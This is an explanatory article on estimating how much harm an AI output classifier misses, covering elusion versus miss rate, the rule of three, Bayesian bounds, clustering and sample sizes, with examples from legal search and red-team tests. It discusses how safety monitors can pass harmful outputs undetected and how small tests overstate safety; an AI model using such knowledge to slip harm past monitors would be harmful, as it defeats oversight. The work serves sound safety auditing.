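# How many outputs must be audited to bound a harm classifier's miss rate when harm is rare

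## What an audit of passed outputs measures

A harm classifier automatically reads an AI system's outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, and marks each one as harmful or not. It typically scores every output and flags those above a threshold set by the operator, who may then block a flagged output, log it or send it to a human reviewer. The other outputs pass, and usually nobody looks at them again. What counts as harm depends on the deployment. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to stop a story-writing model from adding text in which a character is injured. Social media platforms run similar classifiers over users' posts to find hate speech.

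No harm classifier catches everything, so an operator needs to estimate how much harm it misses. The usual method is to have people review a random sample of the outputs it passed. When harm is rare, nearly everything in the sample will be harmless, and reviewers will often find no harm at all. They may have to read tens of thousands of outputs before that result puts a useful upper limit on how much harm the classifier misses.

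### Why reading the flagged outputs is not enough

Suppose an AI system produces 10 million outputs in a month and its harm classifier flags 20,000 of them. Experts read all 20,000 and judge half to be harmful. (Assume for now that the experts make no mistakes.) The operator now knows that the classifier caught 10,000 harmful outputs and raised 10,000 false alarms, but not how many harmful outputs it missed. The expert review would give the same result whether the other 9,980,000 outputs included no harmful ones or 100,000.

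A change in the number of flagged outputs is little help in estimating the miss rate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that when a platform takes down more hate speech, the cause may be more hate speech, stricter moderation or a change of policy. The Act, an EU law, requires platforms to report indicators of the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They argue that accuracy in the literal sense, the share of all decisions that were correct, is the wrong measure when one class is rare. If the classifier in the 10-million-output example missed 10,000 harmful outputs on top of its 10,000 false alarms, it was right 99.8% of the time, the same as a classifier that never flagged anything.

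### The four cells

Every output falls into one of four cells, according to whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flagged it. With M for the unknown number of misses, the month looks like this:

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| **Passed** | M | 9,980,000 − M | 9,980,000 |
| **Total** | 10,000 + M | 9,990,000 − M | 10,000,000 |

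All the basic rates are one cell or total divided by another:

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | harmful outputs ÷ all outputs | (10,000 + M) ÷ 10,000,000 |
| Precision | harmful flagged outputs ÷ flagged outputs | 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 50% |
| Caught-harm rate (d) | harmful flagged outputs ÷ all outputs | 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1 in 1,000 |
| Recall | harmful flagged outputs ÷ harmful outputs | 10,000 ÷ (10,000 + M) |
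| Miss rate (m) | harmful passed outputs ÷ harmful outputs | M ÷ (10,000 + M) |
| Elusion (e) | harmful passed outputs ÷ passed outputs | M ÷ 9,980,000 |

Precision and the caught-harm rate do not involve M, so reading the flagged outputs is enough to establish them. The caught-harm rate equals the flagged share times precision, here 0.2% × 50% = 0.1%. The base rate is at least this high, so at least 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, even if the classifier missed none.

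The caught-harm rate has to count verified harm, not flags. Douglas Forrest, in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026), complains that lawyers who check document searches often skip this verification and treat every document marked relevant as truly relevant. An operator who did the same here would count all 20,000 flags as catches, although only 10,000 were truly harmful. If the classifier had also missed 10,000 harmful outputs, its miss rate would appear to be a third instead of a half.

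The operator wants to know the miss rate, but measuring it directly would take a random sample of harmful outputs, and nobody has a list of harmful outputs to draw from. One alternative is to sample from all outputs, flagged or not, until enough harmful ones turn up, and then count how many of those the classifier flagged. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, calculated the sample size this method needs for document searches. To estimate recall to within 3 percentage points at 98% confidence, reviewers need a random sample containing 1,508 relevant documents. If about 1 output in 1,000 is harmful, finding 1,508 harmful outputs would take about 1.5 million reviews.

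Auditing passed outputs is practical because they are logged, and anyone with access to the log can sample them. Such an audit measures elusion.

### Elusion and the miss rate

Elusion and the miss rate have the same numerator, the number of harmful outputs that passed. Elusion divides it by all passed outputs, while the miss rate divides it by all harmful outputs. When harm is rare, these denominators differ greatly.

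| Misses (M) | Elusion | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 99,800 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 9,980 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 998 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 1 in 111 | 90% |

An elusion of 1 in 998 sounds excellent. In this example it belongs to a classifier that lets through half of all harm.

*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) describes a common error among lawyers, who see an elusion of 3% and conclude that recall must be 97%. In its example, a collection of a million documents contains 100,000 relevant ones. The software selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 it discards, so elusion is only 5% even though the search missed 45% of the relevant documents.

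Elusion also depends on how many harmless outputs the classifier passes. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, note that in a large collection with few relevant documents, a search that finds nothing relevant can still have low elusion. Likewise, if 20,000 of the 10 million outputs are harmful and the classifier flags none of those 20,000, elusion is about 0.2% but the miss rate is 100%. Suppose instead that the classifier misses 10,000 of the harmful outputs, and the operator then adds a product whose 10 million monthly outputs are all harmless and all pass. Elusion falls by about half, but the miss rate stays at 50%.

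"False negative rate" ordinarily means the miss rate, but some authors use it, or something close to it, for elusion. Ziegler and colleagues do both in one paper. They first define the failure rate of the whole system as "the false negative rate on filtered generator outputs", which most naturally means elusion, the share of passed completions that contain an injury. In their results, the false negative rate of the baseline classifier is 2 missed injuries out of 2,447, a miss rate of about 1 in 1,200. Contractors had labelled all 100,033 snippets in that test set, so elusion can be calculated too. The classifier wrongly flagged 25.5% of the harmless snippets, which leaves roughly 72,700 that passed. Elusion is therefore 2 in 72,700, or about 1 in 36,000, which is about a thirtieth of the miss rate.

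Legal writers also describe elusion in terms of false negatives. For example, *Introducing "ei-Recall"* (2015), a post on Ralph Losey's legal search blog, e-Discovery Team, refers to it as the "percentage of False Negatives" in a sample of discarded documents. Published formulas can also be wrong. Oard and Webber swap the formulas for sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity, and Roitblat gives recall the denominator that belongs to precision. Whatever name an author uses, readers can tell which rate is meant by checking what the number of misses is divided by.

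### Where the test came from

Lawyers faced this problem before AI developers did. In American civil litigation, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the case. A company may hold millions of documents, so software does much of the sorting, and the other side wants to know what relevant documents the software missed.

A 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron gave early evidence that people running a search are poor judges of how much they have missed. It followed lawyers defending a case about a train in the San Francisco Bay Area that had failed to stop at the end of the line. The lawyers searched a collection of about 40,000 documents until they were confident that they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Blair and Maron then had the same lawyers judge a sample of the documents that the searches had not retrieved, and estimated that the lawyers had found only about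 20%. Roitblat explains that the lawyers had not thought of all the words people used for what happened. People on the railway's side had written of "the unfortunate incident", the victims' side of an "accident" or a "disaster", and others of an "event" or a "difficulty". Nothing in the documents the lawyers retrieved could have alerted them to the words they had missed.

Roitblat gave the test its modern form in 2007, when he presented elusion as a new measure for litigation. He modelled its use on factory quality control, where an inspector accepts a batch only if a random sample contains no defects. Reviewers read a random sample of the documents that the search rejected. If they find even one relevant document, the team revises the search and draws a fresh sample, repeating this until a sample contains none. Roitblat acknowledges in a footnote that drawing repeatedly adds a small chance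 of error. The test caught on among lawyers, and by 2018 a federal court had made it part of a discovery order (e-Discovery Team, *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*, 2018). In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) write that elusion "has mostly seen use in the law" and describe it as precision in the unreviewed documents.

The same test works for a harm classifier, with "harmful" in place of "relevant" and "passed" in place of "discarded", because the arithmetic doesn't depend on the items being legal documents. A harm classifier also sorts a very large pile in which few items matter, and having experts read all of it is also too expensive. But a lawsuit has a fixed collection of documents, whereas a deployed AI system keeps producing outputs, so an audit of March's outputs applies only to March. Harm can also be much rarer than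 relevance. Ahmadia and colleagues give 2% as an example of a collection with few relevant documents. The harm known to exist in the 10-million-output example comes to 0.1%, and one would hope that some of the worst harms are far rarer than that.

### Random samples and 95% confidence

The test needs a simple random sample, which means that every possible set of n passed outputs is equally likely to be the set that reviewers read. To draw one, the operator numbers the month's passed outputs and uses a random number generator to choose n of them. Outputs that scored just below the threshold or that users complained about can't serve as the sample. Reading those may well turn up more harm per hour and is sensible for other reasons, but the share of harm among them does not indicate the share among all 9,980,000 passed outputs.

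Even a proper random sample can contain a larger or smaller share of harm than the outputs it was drawn from, so statisticians attach a confidence level to their conclusions. If auditors report with 95% confidence that elusion is at most u, the 95% describes the method they used to calculate u. If they repeatedly drew new samples from the same outputs and calculated a new u from each, at least 95% of those figures would be at or above the true elusion. Up to 5% would be too low, and the auditors would have no way of telling whether theirs was one of them. An operator who audits every month for five years should be prepared for about three of the sixty upper bounds to be too low.

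Saying that elusion has a 95% probability of being below u requires an assumption about how likely each value of elusion was before sampling. The ordinary confidence calculation makes no such assumption, so the statement does not mean this, although people often read it that way.

The confidence level is a convention. Roitblat used 98%, and a cautious operator could go higher by reviewing more outputs. When auditors want a range, statisticians commonly split the 5% between the chance that the whole range is too low and the chance that it is too high. An audit for missed harm needs only a ceiling, so the entire 5% can go to the chance that the ceiling is too low. If the auditors find no harm in n sampled outputs, that ceiling is about 3/n.

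The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance in which outputs are sampled, not for other errors, such as reviewers failing to recognise a harmful output.

Luck can greatly affect an audit's result. If the classifier misses 10,000 harmful outputs, half of the total, then one passed output in 998 is harmful. A random sample of 1,000 passed outputs will contain one harmful output on average, but more than a third of such samples will contain none.

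## What a sample with no findings proves

Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a clean audit of 10,000 outputs than for a clean audit of 1,000. If the classifier in the 10-million-output example missed half of all harm, a random sample of 10,000 passed outputs would come up clean about once in 23,000 tries. The upper bound on elusion is the rate of harm among passed outputs above which luck is no longer a plausible explanation. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a sample would have a 5% chance of coming up clean.

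### The rule of three

Suppose a share e of the passed outputs is harmful. A randomly chosen passed output is then harmless with probability 1 − e, and n independently chosen outputs are all harmless with probability (1 − e)^n. The higher the elusion, the smaller that probability. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which it is exactly 5%:

(1 − e)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

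e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Logarithms lead to a form that people can work out in their heads. The first equation is the same as n × ln(1 − e) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is −2.996. For small e, ln(1 − e) is very nearly −e. So n × e is about 3, and

e ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. If the true elusion is above the bound, fewer than 5% of samples come out clean.

| Outputs reviewed, none harmful | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
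|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.00999% | 0.01% |

The shortcut always slightly overstates the bound, so it errs on the side of caution. The excess is about 5% of the bound at n = 30 and 0.2% at n = 3,000. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten requires about ten times as many reviews.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Their examples included a surgeon's perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. In 1995, Eypasch's *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a death or lost limb caused by surgical injury to a major blood vessel,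 but the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 in some series and 12 in 100 in others. Some surgeons had already declared one of these operations the method of choice, and Eypasch called such statements "premature or even irresponsible" if they rested on single studies.

### Other confidence levels

For a different confidence level, auditors replace the 0.05 in the equation with the risk of error they accept, which also changes the numerator.

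| Confidence | Upper bound after a clean sample |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.30/n |
| 95% | 3.00/n |
| 98% | 3.91/n |
| 99% | 4.61/n |
| 99.9% | 6.91/n |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 54% more reviews for the same bound, whereas halving the bound at the same confidence level doubles the number of reviews.

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so its upper end solves (1 − e)^n = 0.025 and comes to about 3.7/n. Auditors who use a published table may find this version, as in McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, which lists 3.69 for no events. The one-sided limit and the two-sided interval are both valid, but auditors need to choose between them before they see the results. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a reference text for physicists, warns against "flip-flopping", which means deciding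 after seeing the data whether to report an upper limit or a two-sided interval. For some true rates, this makes the real confidence lower than the stated 95%.

### When reviewers find something

An audit that turns up one harmful output still yields an upper bound. The question becomes how high elusion could be before a sample with one finding *or fewer* would be a 5% event. For one finding the equation is

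(1 − e)^n + n × e × (1 − e)^(n−1) = 0.05

where the first term is the chance of no harmful outputs and the second the chance of exactly one. With more findings the sum gets more terms. Statisticians call the result the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two authors who published the method in 1934, and the rule of three is its zero-findings case. Except in special cases there is no neat formula, but ordinary spreadsheet functions can solve the equation. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, shows how. For rare harm, the numerators that the Particle Data Group tabulates are accurate enough:

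| Harmful outputs found | Best estimate of elusion | 95% upper bound | Bound if n = 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1/n | 4.74/n | about 1 in 6,300 |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.30/n | about 1 in 4,800 |
| 3 | 3/n | 7.75/n | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 10 | 10/n | 16.96/n | about 1 in 1,800 |

The first finding raises the bound by a little over half, but a larger sample can more than offset this. One harmful output in 30,000 gives a bound of about 1 in 6,300, while a clean sample of 10,000 gives a higher bound of 1 in 3,333. Roitblat's test, which tolerates no findings, would reject the larger sample and accept the smaller one, but an operator who wants to know how much harm gets through should prefer the larger sample because its bound is lower.

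### Sampling from a finite batch

The derivation multiplies 1 − e by itself n times, which assumes that the share of harmful outputs is the same at every draw. In practice, auditors don't put outputs back after reading them. Each harmless output they remove slightly raises the harmful share of the rest, so a long clean run is a little less likely than the formula implies, and the true bound is a little lower. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the exact bound. When a clean sample is a small part of a batch of N outputs, the correction lowers the bound by a fraction of roughly n/(2N), half the share of the batch that auditors have read.

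This reduction is very small in the running example. A sample of 30,000 is 0.3% of the 9,980,000 passed outputs, so the bound falls by about 0.15%, from 997 missed harmful outputs to 995. In Scholz's example, the sample is a larger share, 50 of 2,500 items, and 11 of the sampled items are defective. The upper bound on the defective share falls from 33.78% to 33.64%.

The correction matters when reviewers can read much of the batch. Suppose a small product's classifier passes 10,000 outputs in a month, and reviewers read 5,000 of them and find no harm. The rule of three gives an upper bound of six harmful outputs in the whole batch. But if there were five, the chance that all of them fell in the unread half would be about 1 in 32. For four, the chance is about 1 in 16, which is above 5%, so the correct upper bound is four.

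This tighter bound applies only to the batch itself. A claim about the classifier's usual elusion on similar traffic requires the ordinary 3/n bound.

### How often a bad system looks clean

The same formula also gives the probability that a system with a known rate of harm will produce a sample with no harmful outputs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this probability for safety tests that send a model a fixed set of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Two of the columns below match the sizes of existing test sets, AdvBench with 520 prompts and the largest suite Kaur reviewed with 2,100.

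| True rate of harm | n = 520 | n = 2,100 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The chance of finding no harmful outputs is about 36.8% whenever the sample is just large enough to contain one on average. An evaluator might naturally choose that size, for example by reading 10,000 outputs to look for a harm that occurs once in 10,000. Kaur calculates that evaluators need 29,956 trials to bring the chance of a clean result below 5% at that rate. The rule of three, solved for n, gives approximately the same number, 30,000.

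When harm is rare, a small test will probably find none. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts will give none in 520 prompts 95% of the time, and models with a rate ten times lower or somewhat higher will usually produce the same result. Zero harmful answers in 520 prompts still gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174, and Kaur's paper recommends that laboratories report that figure instead of saying only that they observed no harm.

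### The Bayesian alternative

Bayesian methods can give a probability that elusion, e, is below 3/n. They start from a prior, which describes how likely each value of e was before sampling. They then multiply the prior for each value by (1 − e)^n, the chance of a clean sample at that value, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, there is a 95% probability that e is below about 3/(n + 1). For any sizeable sample, this is almost the same as the rule of three, and Cook (2010) notes in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* that a Bayesian can then say "p is probably less than 3/N".

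The agreement depends partly on the choice of prior. Statisticians have proposed several "noninformative" priors, meant to express ignorance. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) showed in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that only two of the common ones, the uniform prior that Cook used and one due to Zellner, lead to the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight near 0 and 100% and gives a bound of about 1.9/n. The choice would matter little in a sample with many findings, but in a sample with none it changes the bound by more than a third.

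This is why *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that analysts should use what they already know instead of a uniform prior. A uniform prior assigns an even chance to the rate being above 50%, which nobody believes about a serious side effect or about the outputs of a working chatbot. The paper's example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior centred on the old risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients without a serious reaction, their 95% bound is 0.11%, about a sixteenth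 of the rule-of-three figure.

Much of that improvement comes from the prior. Before any patient had received the new agent, the prior's 95% bound was 0.75%, less than half the bound the rule of three gives after 167 patients. Relying on the prior is sensible if the new agent resembles the old one, but if it doesn't, 167 patients are too few to correct the mistake reliably.

They also argue that a cautious bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average rate from their Bayesian analysis gave 5.3%. The bound overstated the false-positive rate, which made the disorder look less likely. Adding bounds together causes a related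 problem, which *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes as pessimism that compounds. If an operator finds nothing in n outputs and reports a bound of 3/n for each of ten kinds of harm, the bounds add up to 30/n, even though the same sample supports a bound of 3/n for all ten kinds combined.

Frequentists reply that the Clopper-Pearson bound has at least its stated coverage whatever the true rate is, and requires no agreement on a prior. The bound can be more cautious than necessary, but Scholz, whose applications include aircraft accidents and the Space Shuttle, prefers it to shorter intervals for rare events because of this guarantee, and counts any excess caution as a "bonus or precaution". Avoiding a prior matters in a harm audit because the operator would usually choose it and also benefits from a low bound. A regulator may not share the operator's confidence in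 its own classifier. The rule of three therefore seems the better main figure for a published audit, while an operator allocating next month's review budget has good reason to use everything it knows. The Particle Data Group suggests a check that is useful in both cases, which is to calculate how much probability lies inside the confidence interval under a few reasonable priors and to distrust the interval if the result is well below the stated confidence.

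Bayesian reasoning also helps predict how many harmful outputs a second audit of the same size might find, which the rule of three does not. The rule's bound of 3/n limits the average number of harmful outputs in a sample of n to three, but individual samples vary around that average. With a uniform prior, the chance that the second audit finds three or fewer is 93.75%, just short of 95%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" instead. The chance that the second audit also finds none is only about one half.

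### Near-duplicates and outputs from one conversation

The rule of three assumes independent draws. A simple random sample from a large log comes very close to this, even if the log is full of near-duplicates, because the random number generator picks each output without regard to its neighbours. The outputs are no longer independent draws when auditors sample whole conversations and read every output in them. Auditors may do this because a reviewer often needs the conversation to judge an answer and has then read most of it anyway. But if a user spends a conversation asking for recipes, the tenth recipe adds little to what the first nine showed about harm. Harmful outputs also cluster within conversations, so a sample of conversations can easily miss all of them.

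The usual correction is to divide the sample size n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which gives an effective sample size. The average number of outputs per conversation is m, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two outputs from the same conversation are than two from different conversations. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if each conversation is entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

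Suppose reviewers read 30,000 passed outputs, 10 from each of 3,000 conversations, and find no harm. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the effective sample size is about 15,800 and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,300. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the rule of three is only a rough method, and recommends a model that represents the clustering directly, such as the beta-binomial. With the same m and ρ, the beta-binomial gives a bound of about 1 in 7,000.

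A clean audit also can't be used to estimate ρ, because reviewers can't see whether harmful outputs cluster when they have found none. The operator has to take a value from elsewhere, perhaps from how flagged outputs cluster, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. The effective sample size is then the number of conversations, 3,000, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

Published safety results don't always make clear which unit they count. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early chatbot. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts, 1,640 in total, and reported that 4 prompts had produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It didn't report how many such responses there were. The 95% interval for the share of prompts is therefore 0.33% to 3.09%, but readers can't calculate the share of responses, which is the rate users would encounter.

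### Which traffic the bound covers

A clean sample bounds harm only in the outputs that could have been selected. Kaur gives an extreme case in which all the harm sits in a region that the test almost never reaches and real users almost always do. A perfect test score is then compatible with a harm rate close to 100% in use. Kaur also compared the prompts of two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as they were to the real queries. This difference is partly by design, since the test prompts imitate attackers and most users are not attackers, but it means that a clean test is weak evidence about ordinary use.

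An audit of passed outputs avoids this problem for the month it covers, because the sample comes from real use. It gives no bound for the following month, when the operator may have changed the model or the classifier's threshold, or users may have found a new way to get harmful answers past the classifier. Pooling twelve clean monthly audits of 2,500 outputs each, from months with equal traffic, bounds the average elusion for the year at 1 in 10,000, but the bound for any single month is still 3/2,500, or 1 in 833.

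A clean sample also gives a much weaker bound for a small part of the traffic than for the whole. If 1% of passed outputs are in Swahili, a clean sample of 30,000 will contain about 300 of them. The upper bound is 1 in 10,000 for all traffic but 1 in 100 for Swahili.

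## Converting the bound into a miss rate

If a sample of 30,000 passed outputs contains no harmful ones, the upper bound on elusion is 1 in 10,000. What this implies about the miss rate depends on how much harm the classifier caught. It can have missed only a small part of the harm if it caught one harmful output per 1,000 outputs, but it may have missed most of the harm if it caught one per 100,000.

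### The conversion formula

Let f be the share of all outputs that the classifier flags. The passed outputs are then a share 1 − f of the total, and a share e of those is harmful, so missed harm makes up e(1 − f) of all outputs. Caught harm makes up d. The miss rate is missed harm divided by missed and caught harm together:

m = e(1 − f) / [e(1 − f) + d]

In the running example, f is 0.2% and d is 0.1%. After a clean sample of 30,000, elusion is at most 0.01%, so the classifier missed at most 998 harmful outputs among the month's 10 million. It caught 10,000, so the miss rate is at most 998 ÷ 10,998, or 9.1%.

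| Outputs reviewed, none harmful | Upper bound on elusion | Upper bound on misses | Upper bound on miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 99,800 | 91% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9,980 | 50% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 998 | 9% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1% |

The first few hundred reviews barely lower the upper bound on the miss rate. The bound starts at 100%, and 300 clean reviews lower it only to 91%. Once it is below about 10%, ten times as many clean reviews lower it roughly tenfold.

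With f and d fixed, a higher elusion always means a higher miss rate. So whenever the bound on elusion is correct, the bound on the miss rate is too, and the confidence stays at 95%. This requires an exact count of the catches, which the operator in the example has because experts read all 20,000 flagged outputs. Wei and colleagues also say that auditors can put the ends of the elusion interval straight into the formula if the number of catches is exact, but they recommend simulation if it is an estimate.

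Harmful outputs found in the audit change only the numerator of the elusion bound. Finding one in the 30,000 audited outputs raises the numerator from 3.00 to 4.74 and the bound on the miss rate from 9.1% to 13.6%.

The best estimate of the miss rate after any clean sample is zero, which can be badly wrong. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 3,000 more among 100,000 unretrieved ones, so its true recall is 25%. A random sample of 100 unretrieved documents has about a 1 in 21 chance of containing no relevant ones, in which case the estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own systems this way have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a small sample is less likely to turn up a miss.

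Lawyers have used the same conversion for years. In 2015 e-Discovery Team named it "ei-Recall" (elusion interval recall) and proposed it to replace a "hodgepodge" of methods, most of them statistically invalid. In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, Lilith Bat-Leah shows how much the miss rate depends on the number of relevant documents already found (TAR, or technology-assisted review, is document review with the help of sorting software). In each of two imaginary lawsuits, reviewers sample 383 of 100,000 discarded documents and find 5 relevant ones, which suggests that the discards contain between 400 and 3,000. In the first lawsuit, the team has already found 30,000 relevant documents, so it missed between 1% and 9% of the total. In the second, it has found 4,000, so it missed between 9% and 43%.

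### Sample sizes for a target miss rate

An operator planning an audit needs the formula in reverse. Let m* be the highest miss rate the operator is willing to accept. Setting m equal to m* and solving for elusion gives the highest acceptable elusion:

e* = m*d / [(1 − m*)(1 − f)]

A clean sample of n gives a bound of about 3/n, so the operator needs 3/n to equal e*:

n ≈ 3(1 − f)(1 − m*) / (m*d)

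A miss rate of 10% means one miss for every nine catches. In the running example there is one catch per 1,000 outputs, so a 10% limit allows one miss per 9,000 outputs. If the classifier were exactly at that limit, a sample of 27,000 outputs would contain three misses on average, and would contain none only about 5% of the time.

The operator needs about 57,000 clean reviews to bound the miss rate at 5%, and about 296,000 to bound it at 1%. The table gives the number of reviews needed at other caught-harm rates, assuming half of all flags are correct.

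| Caught-harm rate (d) | m* = 50% | m* = 20% | m* = 10% | m* = 5% | m* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 290 | 1,200 | 2,600 | 5,600 | 29,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 27,000 | 57,000 | 296,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 120,000 | 270,000 | 570,000 | 2.97 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 2.7 million | 5.7 million | 29.7 million |

If caught harm is ten times rarer, the audit needs ten times as many reviews. Once d is fixed, the classifier's precision has little effect on the sample size. If only a tenth of the flags in the running example were correct, the classifier would have to flag 100,000 outputs to catch the same 10,000 harmful ones, and the sample needed for a 10% bound would shrink by less than 1%.

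The last figure in the table is about three times the number of outputs in the example's month, so the correction for a finite batch matters a great deal at that sample size. A classifier with 100 catches meets a 1% target only if it missed at most one harmful output. Ruling out two misses requires a clean sample of about 7.8 million of the 10 million outputs.

All these figures are minimums because they assume reviewers find no misses, and a good classifier can still fail such a test by bad luck. Bat-Leah uses a larger sample to allow for some misses. In her second lawsuit, the target is 75% recall, so with 4,000 relevant documents found, at most 1,333 can have been missed, or 1.33% of the 100,000 discards. She chooses a sample of 1,078 discards, which can include up to seven relevant documents and still meet the target. If reviewers found none, a sample of about 225 would be enough.

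The required sample grows as the caught-harm rate, d, falls, whether because harm is rare or because the classifier is bad at catching it. If the classifier catches nothing, d is zero, and no clean sample short of the entire batch can bring the upper bound on its miss rate below 100%.

The same applies to each kind of harm separately, so an operator who cares most about the rarest harms will learn little about them from the overall bound. Suppose 1% of the catches in the running example, or 100 outputs, are instructions for making weapons. For that kind of harm, d is 1 in 100,000. The clean sample of 30,000 limits the overall miss rate to 9%, but the classifier could still be missing 91% of weapons instructions.

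### Dividing by a base rate

If the operator already knows the base rate b from some other source, the miss rate is missed harm divided by b:

m = e(1 − f) / b

and the clean sample needed for a target is

n ≈ 3(1 − f) / (m*b)

With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, bounding the miss rate at 10% takes about 30,000 clean reviews. The 27,000 in the table describes a different classifier. If 1 output in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 10% of the harm, it catches 0.9 harmful outputs per 1,000 outputs, and the earlier formula also gives 30,000 at that rate.

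Knowing the base rate therefore spares the operator from checking the flags, but it doesn't reduce the number of passed outputs they must review. But an operator who knows both b and d exactly doesn't need to sample passed outputs, because the miss rate is 1 − d/b. If 1.25 outputs per 1,000 are harmful and the classifier catches 1 per 1,000, it misses 20% of harmful outputs. Wei and colleagues speculate that large social media companies calculate recall internally this way, by comparing the number of posts they take down with the estimated number of violations.

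The difficulty is estimating b. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 30,000 from all outputs, flagged and passed, would contain about 30 harmful ones, and the 95% interval around that count runs from about 20 to 43. That error is much larger than the 3 or so misses that a 10% miss rate would produce among 30 harmful outputs. Dimm makes this objection in *eRecall* to a method lawyers use to estimate recall, which subtracts the estimated misses from the estimated total and divides by the total. The method needs two sampled quantities, and Dimm argues that it takes as many reviews as measuring recall directly to reach the same certainty.

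*Difficulty of Recall Estimation* (Darrell, 2018) gives a rule of thumb that measuring recall directly takes a sample of 400 divided by the base rate, since about 400 relevant items are enough to estimate recall to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection in which a quarter of the documents are relevant, so a sample of 1,600 is enough to find 400. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, finding 400 would take 400,000 reviews. A less demanding standard requires fewer positives. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that 100 confirmed positives give a lower bound of 77.8% on the recall of a scanner whose true recall is about 85%. Finding 100 harmful outputs at 1 in 1,000 would still take about 100,000 reviews.

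Pinterest measures a base rate more cheaply. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily sample in which posts are more likely to be selected if the company's safety models give them high risk scores or if many people saw them, though every post in the day's traffic has some chance. A language model labels the sampled posts, and each post is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias from uneven sampling. The safety models' scores affect the estimate's precision but are never used as labels, so a change in the enforcement threshold doesn't distort the estimate.

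Pinterest measures the share of views that went to violating posts, so it doesn't count posts it removed before anyone saw them. An operator who adapted this method to a harm classifier would have to include the outputs the classifier blocked in the base rate.

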